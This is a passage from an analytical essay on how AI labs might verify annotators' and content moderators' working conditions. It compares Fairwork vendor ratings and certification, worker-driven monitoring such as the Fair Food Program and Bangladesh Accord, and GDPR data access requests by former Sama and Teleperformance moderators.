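A lab choosing between two vendors can compare prices and test labels, but it can learn very little from the vendors' own accounts of how they treat workers. Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025), in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*, identified 116 outsourcing companies that offered data annotation or content moderation. Nineteen of them described themselves as "ethical outsourcing" or "impact sourcing" firms, which set out to hire people from disadvantaged groups. Without independent checks, labs can't tell a vendor that spends money on decent contracts from one that spends it on marketing.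 With independent public scores, labs could pick the better vendor, and the worse one would have a commercial reason to improve.

Vendors seem to value this kind of reputation. In *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) report that an ethical image had helped Sama, an annotation company with offices in Kenya and Uganda, win investors and clients. An assessor may also tell senior managers things they didn't know. When the researchers told Sama's top managers how many of its workers were on one-month contracts, the managers said they had been unaware.

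### How Fairwork scores a vendor

Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, has put this idea into practice. It scores companies out of ten, with up to two points for each of five principles.

| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the local minimum wage for all hours worked, on time and in full | At least a local living wage |
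| Conditions | Protection from strain, injury and distressing material | Paid leave, and help with healthcare where there is no public system |
| Contracts | Clear terms under local law, for at least the length of a long project | A permanent job on offer after three years, severance pay, checks on subcontractors |
| Management | No bullying or discrimination, and a right to appeal against dismissal | Limited surveillance, and appeals against automated decisions |
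| Representation | Freedom to organise, and a written willingness to bargain | A recognised union or a real say in running the company |

A vendor can't earn the second point under a principle without earning the first. Nearly every point has several conditions, and a vendor must meet all of them to earn the point.

Fairwork's researchers use public documents, evidence from managers, and interviews or surveys with workers. They award a point only when they have clear evidence for it. In its second assessment of Sama, Fairwork (2025) stresses that a missing point means only that the researchers couldn't confirm that the company meets the standard, not necessarily that it falls short.

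Worker interviews last about an hour and follow the ten points. Fairwork doesn't seek a representative sample, because it mainly wants to check whether the policies managers describe operate in practice. It finds workers through company lists, site visits, social media, unions and other workers, keeps their identities confidential, and generally pays them more than the local living wage for their time. At Sama in 2023, the researchers interviewed employees the company had invited, but they also reached current and former staff through other workers, without Sama's knowledge, which reduced the risk of hearing only from people managers would have chosen.

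The research team then proposes a score, outside reviewers score the evidence independently, and the two groups meet to agree on a provisional result. The company receives this result with the reasons for it, and can earn points it missed by sending more evidence or changing its policies. Sama had no veto over the 2023 findings and funded neither of its two assessments. Germany's development ministry has funded Fairwork.

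Fairwork lets companies gain points during an assessment because it wants to improve conditions as well as record them. Vendors therefore receive their final score right after several months of advice on how to raise it.

### What the assessments found

| Vendor | Concluded | Evidence from interviews and surveys | Changes made or promised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sama | December 2023 | 46 interviews | 24 | 5 |
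| Humans in the Loop | May 2025 | 19 survey responses, 6 interviews | 14 | 6 |
| Sama | October 2025 | 32 workers | 22 | 3 |
| Appen (one Philippine site) | October 2025 | 129 survey responses, 14 interviews | 15 | 4 |
| Tinkogroup | February 2026 | 23 survey responses, 8 interviews | 15 | Not published |

Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise, got the highest score. It had about 125 active workers in an average quarter, most of them in Syria, who received their work through partner organisations. The company's minimum rate was €4 an hour, but one worker told the researchers that fees took about a quarter of the money. During the assessment, the company began asking at least a tenth of its workers each quarter what they had received. The first round showed that people in some places could be losing up to 40 per cent, which would reduce €4 to €2.40. Testing the labels would not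 have revealed these losses. The company has since raised the minimum to €5 and capped partners' deductions for bank and currency fees at 10 per cent, so a worker on the minimum should now get at least €4.50 an hour before tax.

The score of 6 still depends heavily on new paperwork. Alyanak and colleagues couldn't recruit workers or collect evidence from every partner, partly because some operate in war zones, so they required the company to show that it could monitor its partners itself. The company updated its subcontracting agreement in March 2025, and the research ended in May, which left little time to see whether the new terms worked.

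Appen's score covers an office in Imus, near Manila, with about 1,400 data workers. The company also claims a worldwide "crowd" of more than a million, mostly remote freelancers, but the score does not measure how Appen treats them. The evidence from Imus is fairly good. About 9 per cent of the workforce there answered Fairwork's survey (Fairwork, 2025). Managers circulated the invitation, but volunteers gave the researchers private contact details and dealt with them directly.

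Some of the conditions the Imus workers described affect the quality of the labels as well as the workers. On certain projects, software measured "tool time" and counted workers as idle after two minutes without activity. Workers on these projects were afraid to take all their paid breaks, and one annotator said colleagues clicked her mouse while she went to the toilet. A lab would be wrong to treat those activity records as evidence of careful reading. During the assessment, Appen stopped using the monitoring program Time Doctor and deleted a clause in its privacy notice about collecting data on union membership. It still sends people home without pay when a client has no work for them. Managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, but the same annotator said it had sometimes lasted for months.

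Tinkogroup, an Estonian company, has about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) puts their average earnings at about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, which is above the minimum wage but below estimates of a living wage. The 15 changes include a proper safety policy for people who work from home, with limits on exposure to distressing material, and a right for contractors with three years' service to request a review of their employment status. The company doesn't have to grant anything and may withdraw the policy at its discretion, so the number of changes is a poor guide to how much has improved. Fairwork published no score for Tinkogroup, although it writes in the same document that it reports scores publicly to create accountability. It also writes that a final report need not disclose a score.

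These vendors mostly do annotation other than preference labelling. The workers in Imus tag images and moderate content, Humans in the Loop handles medical and satellite images among other things, and Sama specialised in computer vision before it added generative AI. Fairwork has also rated online platforms, some of which are closer to the RLHF market. The 15 platforms it investigated included Scale AI and Amazon Mechanical Turk (Oxford Internet Institute, 2023). Three scored 5 out of 10, and Fairwork (2023) found no evidence that any of the others met more than three of the ten standards. Those ratings are three years old, and the market has changed a good deal since.

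### What Sama's scores proved, and for how long

Sama asked for the first assessment in early 2023. The researchers visited three of its offices that April and May, and in August they told the company it appeared to meet none of the five principles. Workers had described unpaid overtime, repeated one-month contracts and what one of them called a "culture of fear". During one visit, a worker said the managers weren't shouting as they usually did because the researchers were there. Factory auditors also face the problem of managers behaving differently during visits.

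By December, Sama had made or promised 24 changes and had 5 points. Some were substantial. The company committed to paying everyone at least its estimate of a living wage from 1 September, which meant rises of up to 15 per cent for about 4,000 people. But part of the score was for promises, such as the point Sama earned for contracts after saying it would make one-year contracts the default. Cant and colleagues were stricter about management, withholding the points until a later visit could show that the new policies had worked.

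Fairwork invited Sama to take part in a follow-up in 2024. The company agreed, but refused access to its offices and did not approve a survey of all its workers. The researchers instead found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other organisations and a public appeal. They couldn't confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 commitments. One-year contracts were still not the default, and the company's living wage calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. In October 2025, Sama's score fell to 3.

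The lower score partly reflects stricter marking, so it doesn't show that conditions had become worse. Fairwork had stopped giving points for commitments that hadn't yet led to concrete improvements. It also found that some conditions had improved. For example, contracts now lasted as long as the client's project.

Workers reported that compulsory meetings and corrections to earlier tasks could go unpaid. Sama responded by rewriting its overtime policy to count this as working time, and even under the stricter rule, Fairwork accepted the revision as sufficient evidence for the minimum wage point. Only later payslips could show whether Sama paid workers for that time. The 22 changes that Fairwork recorded also include a rise in Sama's lowest Kenyan salary from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings a month (about $238), or just over 2 per cent.

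Scores also go out of date quickly. A lab that looked up Sama in the summer of 2025 would have found its 2023 score of 5. Six months after the new score, Sama issued redundancy notices because it had lost its contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that the company was winding down.

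*IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) criticises the development organisations that backed this business model for never pricing the risk of depending on one client. Fairwork's ten points don't include that risk either, so a vendor could earn all ten and still collapse when its largest customer leaves. The points do cover severance pay and consultation over redundancies, and Fairwork had warned that long-term job security at Sama was weak.

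A low score can also mislead a lab about whether to leave a vendor. Vota describes a randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, involving 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training course. Those who received the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 per cent more a month than the comparison group, while training alone brought no gain. Sama initially failed every Fairwork principle when it was later assessed, but working there was apparently much better than what many applicants could otherwise get. A lab that sees a score of 3 and moves its contract elsewhere may therefore leave the annotators worse off, though this doesn't excuse unpaid overtime. In such cases, negotiating changes with the vendor, as Fairwork does, makes more sense than a boycott.

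### Certificates for the companies that buy annotation

Fairwork now also offers audits and certificates to the companies at the top of the supply chain, which could include labs. It quotes each client a price based on the number and location of its suppliers. The work has four stages:

1. **Discovery and risk assessment.** Fairwork maps the client's suppliers, reads their contracts, interviews workers and audits conditions against the five principles.
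2. **Action planning.** Fairwork and the client agree on what to fix first and how to measure progress.
3. **Implementation and training.** The client and its suppliers make the changes, and Fairwork trains their staff.
4. **Monitoring and reporting.** Fairwork carries out a follow-up audit, typically 12 to 24 months later.

This approach has one clear advantage over scoring vendors because it examines the buyer's conduct. That matters because a vendor can hardly pay annotators for waiting time if the lab's price doesn't allow for it. *Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2025) relays advice from Keri Lloyd of Article One Advisors, a human rights consultancy, that buyers should trace their subcontractors, check whether their own deadlines and payment terms push suppliers to cut corners, and share the cost of audits.

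A client can stop after the first two stages and keep the audit, or continue and earn a badge, Onboard or Endorsed. Fairwork's *Certification Pathways* is inconsistent about when a company earns Onboard. According to one passage, the company earns it by completing discovery, before the audit of suppliers. According to another, it does so after both the audit and the action plan. Either way, a lab could display the Onboard badge before any annotator's pay or contract had improved. Endorsed is better evidence because the company must first meet expectations in a follow-up audit. Fairwork can also suspend or revoke a badge.

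Outsiders may learn little more than that a client has a certificate. Fairwork keeps audit reports confidential unless the client publishes them, so the public might never find out which vendors it visited, how many people it interviewed or what they said. The Sama assessments, by contrast, are public and show that seven commitments went unconfirmed. The client also pays for the certificate, which creates a possible conflict of interest. Fairwork was frank about Sama, but this offers only limited reassurance because Sama wasn't paying.

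### What the labs promise

Labs had guidance on buying annotation before Fairwork offered them certificates. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include several large labs, published *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*. ("Data enrichment" is its term for annotation and similar work.) It later worked with DeepMind, now part of Google, on guidelines that ask a buyer to do five things:

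- choose a suitable way of paying, and pay everyone more than the local living wage
- run a pilot before the full project
- select workers who suit the task
- give them instructions that somebody has tested
- keep open a regular channel of communication with them.

The pilot matters because it lets the lab measure how long a task really takes. It would soon expose a time limit like the one the Telus worker described.

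Google DeepMind is the clearest adopter of the Partnership's guidance. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, it said that it had based its practices on that guidance and that its contracts required vendors to pay at least a local living wage. Anthropic describes its own standards in its documentation for Claude 4, where it commits to working only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, and refers to wellness standards in its supplier agreement. Contractual duties are useful because the lab can enforce them. But neither company published wage figures, a list of vendors or audit results with its statement, so readers cannot verify that the standards are met.

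Outside evaluators have begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are there to study AI models. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all specialise in testing or interpreting models. Nothing public suggests that any of them will examine annotators' pay or contracts.

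It is less clear what another set of checks will cover. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. The audits are about AI safety, so they seem unlikely to cover annotation labour, although an auditor verifying a lab's account of its training data would have good reason to ask who produced it.

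### When a company refuses

Sama and Humans in the Loop volunteered for their first assessments, and Appen and Tinkogroup agreed to theirs. Vendors with worse conditions can decline, so the ones that take part probably treat workers better than average. A lab that buys from one of the others learns nothing from the assessments about how that vendor treats its workers.

Fairwork replies that it can score a company without the managers' help. If managers refuse to give interviews or evidence, its researchers rely on public documents and on workers. The second Sama assessment supports this to some extent, because several dozen workers came forward even though the company had closed its offices to the researchers. Refusing will also tend to lower a vendor's score, because Fairwork gives points only for what it can confirm.

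Fairwork's approach works best where annotators are already organised. Two Kenyan groups, the Data Labelers Association and Techworker Community Africa, helped it recruit people from Sama. It would be much harder to find freelancers who work alone at home on a project they know only by a nickname. Without a vendor's internal records, researchers may give a secretive but decent employer the same low score as an abusive one. Fairwork's reply also doesn't help with certification, where the lab commissions and pays for the audit and decides whether anyone else may read it.

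## The view that workers must run the monitoring

Fairwork's researchers learned from a worker that Sama's managers had stopped shouting during the visit. Many labour organisers would build all monitoring around workers like this one. Like farmworkers and machinists, annotators are at work every day, so they know which hours go unrecorded and which supervisor to avoid. An assessor who interviews a few dozen of them every two years learns only a little of this.

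But people who know about abuses often have good reasons to keep quiet. An employer can punish someone on a one-month contract by not renewing it. Organisers therefore want worker-driven monitoring, also called worker-driven social responsibility, as well as better interviews. Under this model, workers' organisations sign binding contracts with the companies that buy what the workers produce. The contracts protect anyone who complains and commit the buyers to stop ordering from suppliers that won't correct abuses. The best-documented programmes cover farmworkers in the United States and garment workers in Bangladesh.

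### How the Fair Food Program works

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a group of immigrant farmworkers in Florida, began organising in the early 1990s. It helped prosecutors jail more than a dozen farm employers and supervisors for forced labour, but others soon took their place. In 2001 the Coalition began asking the restaurant chains and supermarkets that bought Florida tomatoes to pay a penny more per pound and to favour growers who followed a code of conduct. The Fair Food Program started in late 2010, when most of the state's tomato growers agreed to join. It now covers more than 20,000 workers, and 14 large buyers have joined.

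The fullest account of the programme is the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025). The Council does the monitoring, so it is describing its own work.

Workers' experience shaped the code, and some of its rules deal with abuses that an outsider might not recognise. Supervisors used to make pickers heap extra tomatoes on full buckets. For every eight to ten buckets, a worker in effect picked another one for nothing, yet a payroll that counted buckets would have looked correct. The code now defines a full bucket, a change that the Council says amounted to a pay rise of up to 10 per cent. Another rule counts paid time from when workers have to be on the farm. Growers had been bringing people to the fields hours before picking began, and many brought them later once they had to pay for those hours. Annotators who wait unpaid for tasks have a similar problem.

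Rules like these help only workers who know about them. Each season, current and former farmworkers from the Coalition hold sessions on the farms to explain them, and the growers pay everyone for their time. The sessions usually take place shortly before an audit, so that workers know their rights when the investigators arrive.

Between audits, workers can call a complaint line at any hour and speak to one of the Council's investigators. The same investigators carry out the audits, checking payroll and housing and interviewing at least half the workers present. The code forbids reprisals, and a supervisor can no longer dismiss someone without involving senior managers. Growers must also employ pickers directly. They used to hire through labour contractors, which made it easier to avoid responsibility for what happened in the fields.

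A grower that fails to correct a violation goes on probation and then faces suspension. All 14 buyers must stop buying from a suspended grower until it has made the changes and passed another audit. Forced labour or child labour leads to immediate suspension. Growers can challenge the Council's proposed resolution of a complaint through arbitration, but only one has.

The buyers also pay a premium on their purchases, and these premiums have come to more than $50 million since 2011. Workers receive at least 87 per cent of the money as a separate line on their payslips, and growers may keep the rest for payroll taxes and administration. Under an ordinary code of conduct, the supplier may have to meet the buyer's standards without being paid more.

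### One complaint and some four thousand others

In the 2022–23 season, workers on one farm complained that a supervisor was sexually harassing them. The Council investigated with the grower and concluded that his behaviour was harassment. The programme requires dismissal for harassment that involves physical contact, so this case presumably didn't. The supervisor received a final warning and had to apologise publicly to his crew to keep his job. The Council wrote the apology, the grower approved it, and senior managers attended the meeting where he delivered it.

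The following season, the Council's auditors interviewed 20 people who worked on or near that crew, and all of them said he had stopped. A final warning is a fairly mild penalty, and without the return visit nobody could have known whether it was enough. Fairwork had no right to make such a visit to Sama's offices.

The Council publishes figures for every season since 2011. Some of them are in this table.

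| Season | Complaints | Violations confirmed | Resolved in under two weeks | Took four weeks or more | Growers suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 107 | 39 | 59% | 32% | 2 |
| 2013–14 | 271 | 101 | 73% | 15% | 3 |
| 2014–15 | 524 | 204 | 71% | 13% | 0 |
| 2018–19 | 261 | 107 | 41% | 31% | 1 |
| 2021–22 | 414 | 118 | 40% | 41% | 0 |
| 2022–23 | 269 | 70 | 38% | 47% | 0 |
| 2023–24 | 284 | 53 | 44% | 40% | 0 |

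(The Council prints a total of 98 complaints for 2022–23, but its own entries for that season add up to 269.)

Over the programme's life, investigators confirmed a violation in 32 per cent of complaints. In another 31 per cent they confirmed no violation, but the grower still agreed to act. They judged 15 per cent invalid. The rest were mostly requests for information, complaints that nobody could investigate, and complaints about employers outside the programme.

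Investigators resolved 54 per cent of cases in under two weeks and 73 per cent in under a month, but they have become slower. The Fair Food Standards Council says this is because clear and serious violations are now rarer, and borderline complaints take longer to negotiate. This is plausible, since confirmed violations have fallen sharply. A rush of complaints can't be the reason, because the slowest season had relatively few. A remedy that takes more than four weeks may come too late for a picker who has moved to another state.

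Workers have recovered about $639,000 in unpaid wages through complaints and audits, or roughly $49,000 a season, which is tiny compared with the premium. Proper timekeeping may now prevent most underpayment, or workers may not report all of it. The total alone isn't enough to tell which.

The programme has suspended growers eight times, mostly in its first three seasons. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers' *2017 Annual Report* (2018) says that the first two growers suspended refused to engage with plans to correct their violations. Seven growers had faced suspension by 2017, according to FreshFruitPortal's *U.S.: Fair Food Program releases 2017 annual report*. Four of them asked to return and met the conditions, and no suspension lasted more than 90 days.

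The programme has suspended no growers since 2019 and put none on probation since 2018. The Council believes that the threat of these penalties is now enough. But the programme might also be going easy on growers because it wants to recruit more of them. That incentive is probably stronger than it used to be, since the number of growers hosting education sessions rose from 15 to 38 in the latest season. Scores for each named farm would help outsiders judge, but the Council's report gives only averages.

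The programme hasn't eliminated fear or abuse. In 2016–17, auditors found reprisals or threats against complainants on about 15 per cent of farms. Workers and the Council also uncovered a case of forced labour in 2016, on a farm that had hired a supervisor the programme had already banned. He was convicted, and the Council has found no further cases.

### The Bangladesh Accord and its successors

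In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people. Some survivors said they had seen cracks but were afraid of losing their jobs if they reported them. Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

The Accord was a contract, unlike most of the codes of conduct that brands had used before. Under its main principles, as listed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, unions could legally enforce the brands' commitments, an independent body oversaw compliance, and brands had to pay factories enough to afford safe workplaces. Brands also had to stop doing business with any factory that refused to operate safely.

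Engineers inspected each factory for structural, fire and electrical hazards. The Accord then published the findings with a repair plan and deadlines, so unions, journalists and rival brands could see which factories were late. A union that thought a brand was breaking the agreement could take the dispute to a joint committee of brands and unions, and then to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's country could enforce the arbitration ruling. Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands in 2016. Both ended in settlements, one worth $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs.

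The parties have since replaced the agreement several times. The 2018 version extended safety committees and training to every factory at any tier of the brands' supply chains, according to Anner's *Binding Power* (2018). In 2020 a new body, the Ready-Made Garment (RMG) Sustainability Council (RSC), took over the work in Bangladesh, with factory owners, brands and unions on its board. The International Accord followed in 2021 and expanded to Pakistan in 2023. The parties re-signed the Pakistan agreement in February 2026, according to an update published with the International Accord's *Report of the Accord pilot safety assessments in Pakistan*.

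By September 2026, 300 brands had signed the International Accord. According to updates published with the Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026), the programme has improved safety at more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh, but hundreds of factories had still not finished their repairs 13 years after Rana Plaza. The current Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal.

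Garment workers have filed more than 4,000 safety and health complaints and have won reinstatement, sick leave, maternity pay and compensation for injuries. But many complaints to the RSC were about matters it had no power to deal with, including wages, contracts and severance pay. In November 2025 the International Accord announced that the complaint line would start to cover these subjects, but by February 2026 the change was on hold, pending a slower rollout to selected factories and brands. The Accord therefore offers strong evidence about inspecting buildings but much weaker evidence about policing pay.

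Organisers have used the same kind of contract against sexual violence. After an investigation by the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour rights group, exposed widespread harassment and assault in Lesotho's textile industry, unions and women's groups there signed an agreement in 2019 with the manufacturer Nien Hsing and brands including Levi Strauss. In 2017 the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's signed the Milk with Dignity contract with dairy workers in Vermont. It requires the company's milk suppliers to follow a code. Luisa, a dairy worker under that programme, told the Fair Food Standards Council that she now gets days off and sick pay.

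### What independent researchers measured

Almost all of these results come from the programmes themselves. Economists have studied Bangladesh independently, but none of their studies isolates the Accord's effect.

Boudreau (2021) ran a randomised trial with the Alliance, a rival group of buyers with no unions among its parties. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, a rule that factory owners fiercely opposed. In half of the trial's 84 factories, chosen at random, the Alliance spent six months enforcing the law closely through compulsory reports, phone calls and site visits. Compliance rose, and stronger committees led to small improvements in objective measures of safety. The enforcement did not harm wages or employment.

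The trial is good evidence that buyers can make suppliers obey a law the suppliers dislike, and that a committee with workers on it does some good. It doesn't show that workers need to run the monitoring, because the buyers ran it.

Studies of the whole industry are less encouraging. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey to compare garment workers with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison groups that followed a similar path before the Rana Plaza disaster. Working conditions improved after the disaster. Women's wages rose at first but later fell by an estimated 20 per cent. The same economists report a similar pattern for job security in a VoxEU article.

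*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, a study published on the free-market Mercatus Center's website, applies the same method to the number of factories and jobs. It estimates that there were 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories in 2016, and 28.3 per cent fewer jobs in 2017, than there would otherwise have been. If those estimates are even roughly right, many people missed out on jobs in the safer factories.

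Boudreau's finding on jobs doesn't refute these estimates. Her trial compared factories that had all been through the Alliance's programme, so it couldn't detect a loss of orders that affected both groups equally. The national studies could, but they measure the combined effect of everything that followed the disaster. The government raised the minimum wage, the Accord and the Alliance both demanded repairs, and buyers became reluctant to use small subcontractors. Some buyers may also have avoided Bangladesh because of the publicity. These figures can't show how many jobs were lost because of the Accord itself, or whether a weaker agreement would have saved them.

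Anner calculates that the price brands paid to Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13 per cent between Rana Plaza and 2018. A factory that has to pay for repairs while earning less for each shirt will look for savings, and wages are an obvious place to find them. This supports the organisers' view that buyers should share the cost, but it is awkward for them that prices fell even though the Accord had a clause on prices. The Fair Food premium is easier to check than such a clause because it appears as a separate amount on invoices and payslips.

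### The comparison with ordinary audits

The case for worker-driven monitoring over ordinary audits rests mainly on how the two work and on a long record of audits that missed abuses. In 2008, auditors backed by the food industry announced in Immokalee that they had found no slave labour on local farms. The same day, according to the Fair Food Standards Council, captive workers broke out of a locked truck, and their identity cards showed they had worked on some of those farms.

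Direct comparisons provide weaker evidence. The Council scores growers on their compliance with the code, and the average rises from 54 out of 100 on entry to 88 after five seasons. But the Council designs the scale and awards the marks, and the later averages include only growers that stayed. The number of growers hosting education sessions fell from 30 in 2013–14 to 15 in 2017–18. If the lowest-scoring growers had dropped out, the average would have risen even if no farm had improved.

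The Council also compares a Tennessee tomato farm before and after it joined the programme. The old owners responded to complaints by storming the workers' housing with guns, while the farm now has air-conditioned rooms and paid education sessions. However, the farm changed hands in 2021, and the new owner, who was the first grower to join the programme, might well have treated workers decently without it.

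The contrast is sharpest for harassment. *New buzzword, same problem* (LeBaron, Anner and Kyritsis, 2019) quotes a webinar by the audit firm Elevate, which had found a single harassment incident in thousands of factory audits in China. The firm doubted that harassment was so rare. The Fair Food Program has a far smaller workforce than those factories must have had, yet its complaints and audits have led to disciplinary action against 61 supervisors for sexual harassment. The countries and industries differ, so these figures shouldn't be turned into a ratio. But so large a gap is hard to explain unless workers tell a trusted complaint line things that they don't tell an auditor.

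The evidence that this kind of monitoring finds more abuse than ordinary audits is fairly strong. The evidence is weaker on whether workers end up better off when wages and lost jobs are also counted, and on which part of the monitoring program contributes most to the results.

### Why advocates reject "worker voice" tools

Audit firms have responded to their critics by asking workers more questions. Elevate bought Laborlink, a tool that surveys workers by mobile phone and collects their grievances. The Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group, has its own survey. These tools are cheap and can reach thousands of people who would never meet an auditor, and anonymity might encourage some to be frank.

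LeBaron and colleagues argue that these tools don't fix the underlying problem. The supplier or its customer still pays the audit firm, which therefore has little reason to pursue unwelcome findings. Workers can report a problem, but they aren't protected if the manager guesses who complained, and they can't make anyone act. Some companies also set up "participation committees" as an alternative to unions, and managers often control these committees. Buyers keep pushing for lower prices and faster delivery, which gives suppliers a reason to suppress anyone who organises.

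Kyritsis, one of the three writers, worked for the Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network, which promotes the rival model, so the writers are not neutral. The Network has since made a similar case in *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, which describes disputes over unpaid wages and severance at three garment factories that audit firms had examined. None of the workers had a satisfactory remedy by June 2025.

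Their argument is persuasive about surveys that carry no consequences for the employer, but it goes too far if it means that surveys never help. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian annotation company, raised its minimum rate and capped deductions after asking its workers what they actually received. No binding contract required these changes, although Fairwork was assessing the company at the time and could withhold points. A survey can work when the employer is willing or an outsider is watching. Workers with hostile employers, who have the most to report, need more than that.

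### Objections and replies

Worker-driven programmes are still small. The Fair Food Program's 20,000 workers are about 1 per cent of US farmworkers, who are usually estimated at two million or more. The Accord covers some 2.5 million workers in Bangladesh, but only in factories that supply its signatories. In October 2025, a fire at a garment factory and a chemical warehouse in Dhaka killed at least 16 people. According to the International Accord, neither site was on its signatories' lists.

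Supporters can point to the 27 new growers in 13 new states that the Fair Food Standards Council counts, but public money brought many of them in. In 2024 the US Department of Agriculture awarded more than $15 million to farms that had joined or were about to join. A private foundation pledged another $3.2 million, or roughly $120,000 a farm, to help the Council bring in and monitor the new farms. A small vendor could not easily pay on its own for investigators to visit once or twice a year and interview half the workforce.

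One reply is that compliance can pay for itself. The International Growth Centre (2025), a research organisation that advises governments, argues that safer Bangladeshi factories can attract large buyers, who then help the factories improve their products. It thinks owners underinvest in safety largely because they don't know this. The argument is reasonable for the first factories to improve but weaker for the last, because a safe building wins few extra orders once every competitor has one.

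Subcontracting is harder to deal with. Monitors can't inspect a workplace they don't know about, and strict rules may tempt a supplier to send work to one. The Fair Food Program avoids much of the problem by making growers employ pickers directly, which is feasible on a farm because the work stays in one place. The Accord of 2018 extended training to all tiers of supplier, but one reaction Bossavie and colleagues describe is that buyers gave less work to small subcontractors. Some people in the most dangerous workshops may therefore have lost their jobs instead of having their workplaces inspected.

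Critics also ask who has the right to speak for workers. Immigrants from Mexico, Haiti and Guatemala founded the Coalition in one Florida town. About two thirds of the workers on the programme's farms are now guest workers on temporary visas, whereas none were when the programme began, and the programme includes farms in Colorado, Chile and South Africa. The Coalition's supporters would reply that workers keep correcting the programme through thousands of interviews and complaints. This is a real safeguard, but it gives workers less power than electing their interviewers would.

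In Bangladesh the dispute is also about employers. LeBaron and colleagues object to committees that managers control, and factory owners now have seats on the board that oversees the Accord's complaint line. The Maquila Solidarity Network's *International Health and Safety Accord* reports that the campaign groups that signed the Accord as witnesses, including the Network, have called for a restructuring of the Bangladesh programme. Owners can answer that repairs go faster when the people who must make them have agreed to the plan. The Fair Food Program also consults growers, but it doesn't let them decide which complaints workers may bring.

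The most serious limitation is that buyers rarely sign without pressure. The Coalition campaigned for nine years before Florida's growers let the programme onto their farms, and the Accord followed more than a thousand deaths. Schueler (2026), in *World's largest houseplant company faces pressure to sign onto worker protections*, describes a current campaign in which worker advocates held a press conference in Florida in September to urge Costa Farms to join Planting Justice, a worker-developed programme. Those advocates had a well-known company to target, whereas campaigners for annotators often don't know which lab is buying the work.

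## The view that the law must force disclosure

Certification and worker-driven monitoring both need a company's consent, which it can refuse, as Sama did when it closed its offices to Fairwork's researchers. Supporters of legal disclosure think evidence about annotators shouldn't depend on that consent. If the law entitles someone to a document, the company has to produce it or explain to a regulator why it hasn't.

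A company's own documents can also settle disputes that testimony can't. A manager might dismiss a worker's account of a one-week contract as a misunderstanding, but that is much harder to do when the contract itself is available.

### Five requests for personal data

The main legal tool so far is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, through a subject access request. The organisation has one month to respond and can take up to two more if the request is complex. A related right lets people ask for some of their data in a machine-readable format.

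*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux et al., 2026) describes how five former content moderators used these rights against their employers to seek documents they had never been given, including contracts and non-disclosure agreements. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss data rights group, ran the project with the African Content Moderators Union. Three of the moderators had worked in Kenya for Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company. The other two, whom the paper lists under Nigeria, had worked for Sama.

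European law reached the moderators through their employers. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama, which was based in San Francisco, had offices in the Netherlands. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the GDPR also covers any organisation that moves personal data into or out of the EU, wherever the workers live, but the text of the regulation is narrower. Article 3 covers data processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, and processing by companies elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The moderators' best argument is therefore that their employers' European offices were involved in handling their data.

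Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied instead. They gave way, at least partly, when the workers insisted, so no court or regulator had to decide who was right. Another vendor might not give way. (Kenya's own Data Protection Act of 2019 also includes a right of access, so a worker there could try both.)

The workers first looked up each company's privacy policy and its procedure for data requests, and listed the data they knew it had collected about them. They then asked the company to confirm that it held their data. Once it had, they sent a longer request naming the categories they wanted. If the answer was incomplete, they sent up to three follow-ups, the last of which invoked their fundamental rights. Each worker went through the files privately with a sociologist before deciding what to share with the others. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

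Teleperformance made the workers use an online form that couldn't handle a request for access and a request for portable data at the same time. The company's replies came from an address that didn't accept answers, and one contained a broken link. The researchers doubt that people without legal support would have persisted.

| Worker | Employer | Employment terms received | Non-disclosure agreement | Payslips |
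|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter | No | Unusable link |
| 2 | Teleperformance | None | No | Unusable link |
| 3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter | No | Unusable link |
| 4 | Sama | Contract, extension and offer letters | Yes, complete only after a second request | Some |
| 5 | Sama | Contract and extension | Yes | Some |

The payslip links led to a staff portal. Two of the former employees no longer had their login details, and the third got in but couldn't download anything. Sama sent much fuller files for two people, but the files didn't match even though the two had done similar jobs. Worker 4's first copy of the non-disclosure agreement lacked the page with clauses 4 to 11.

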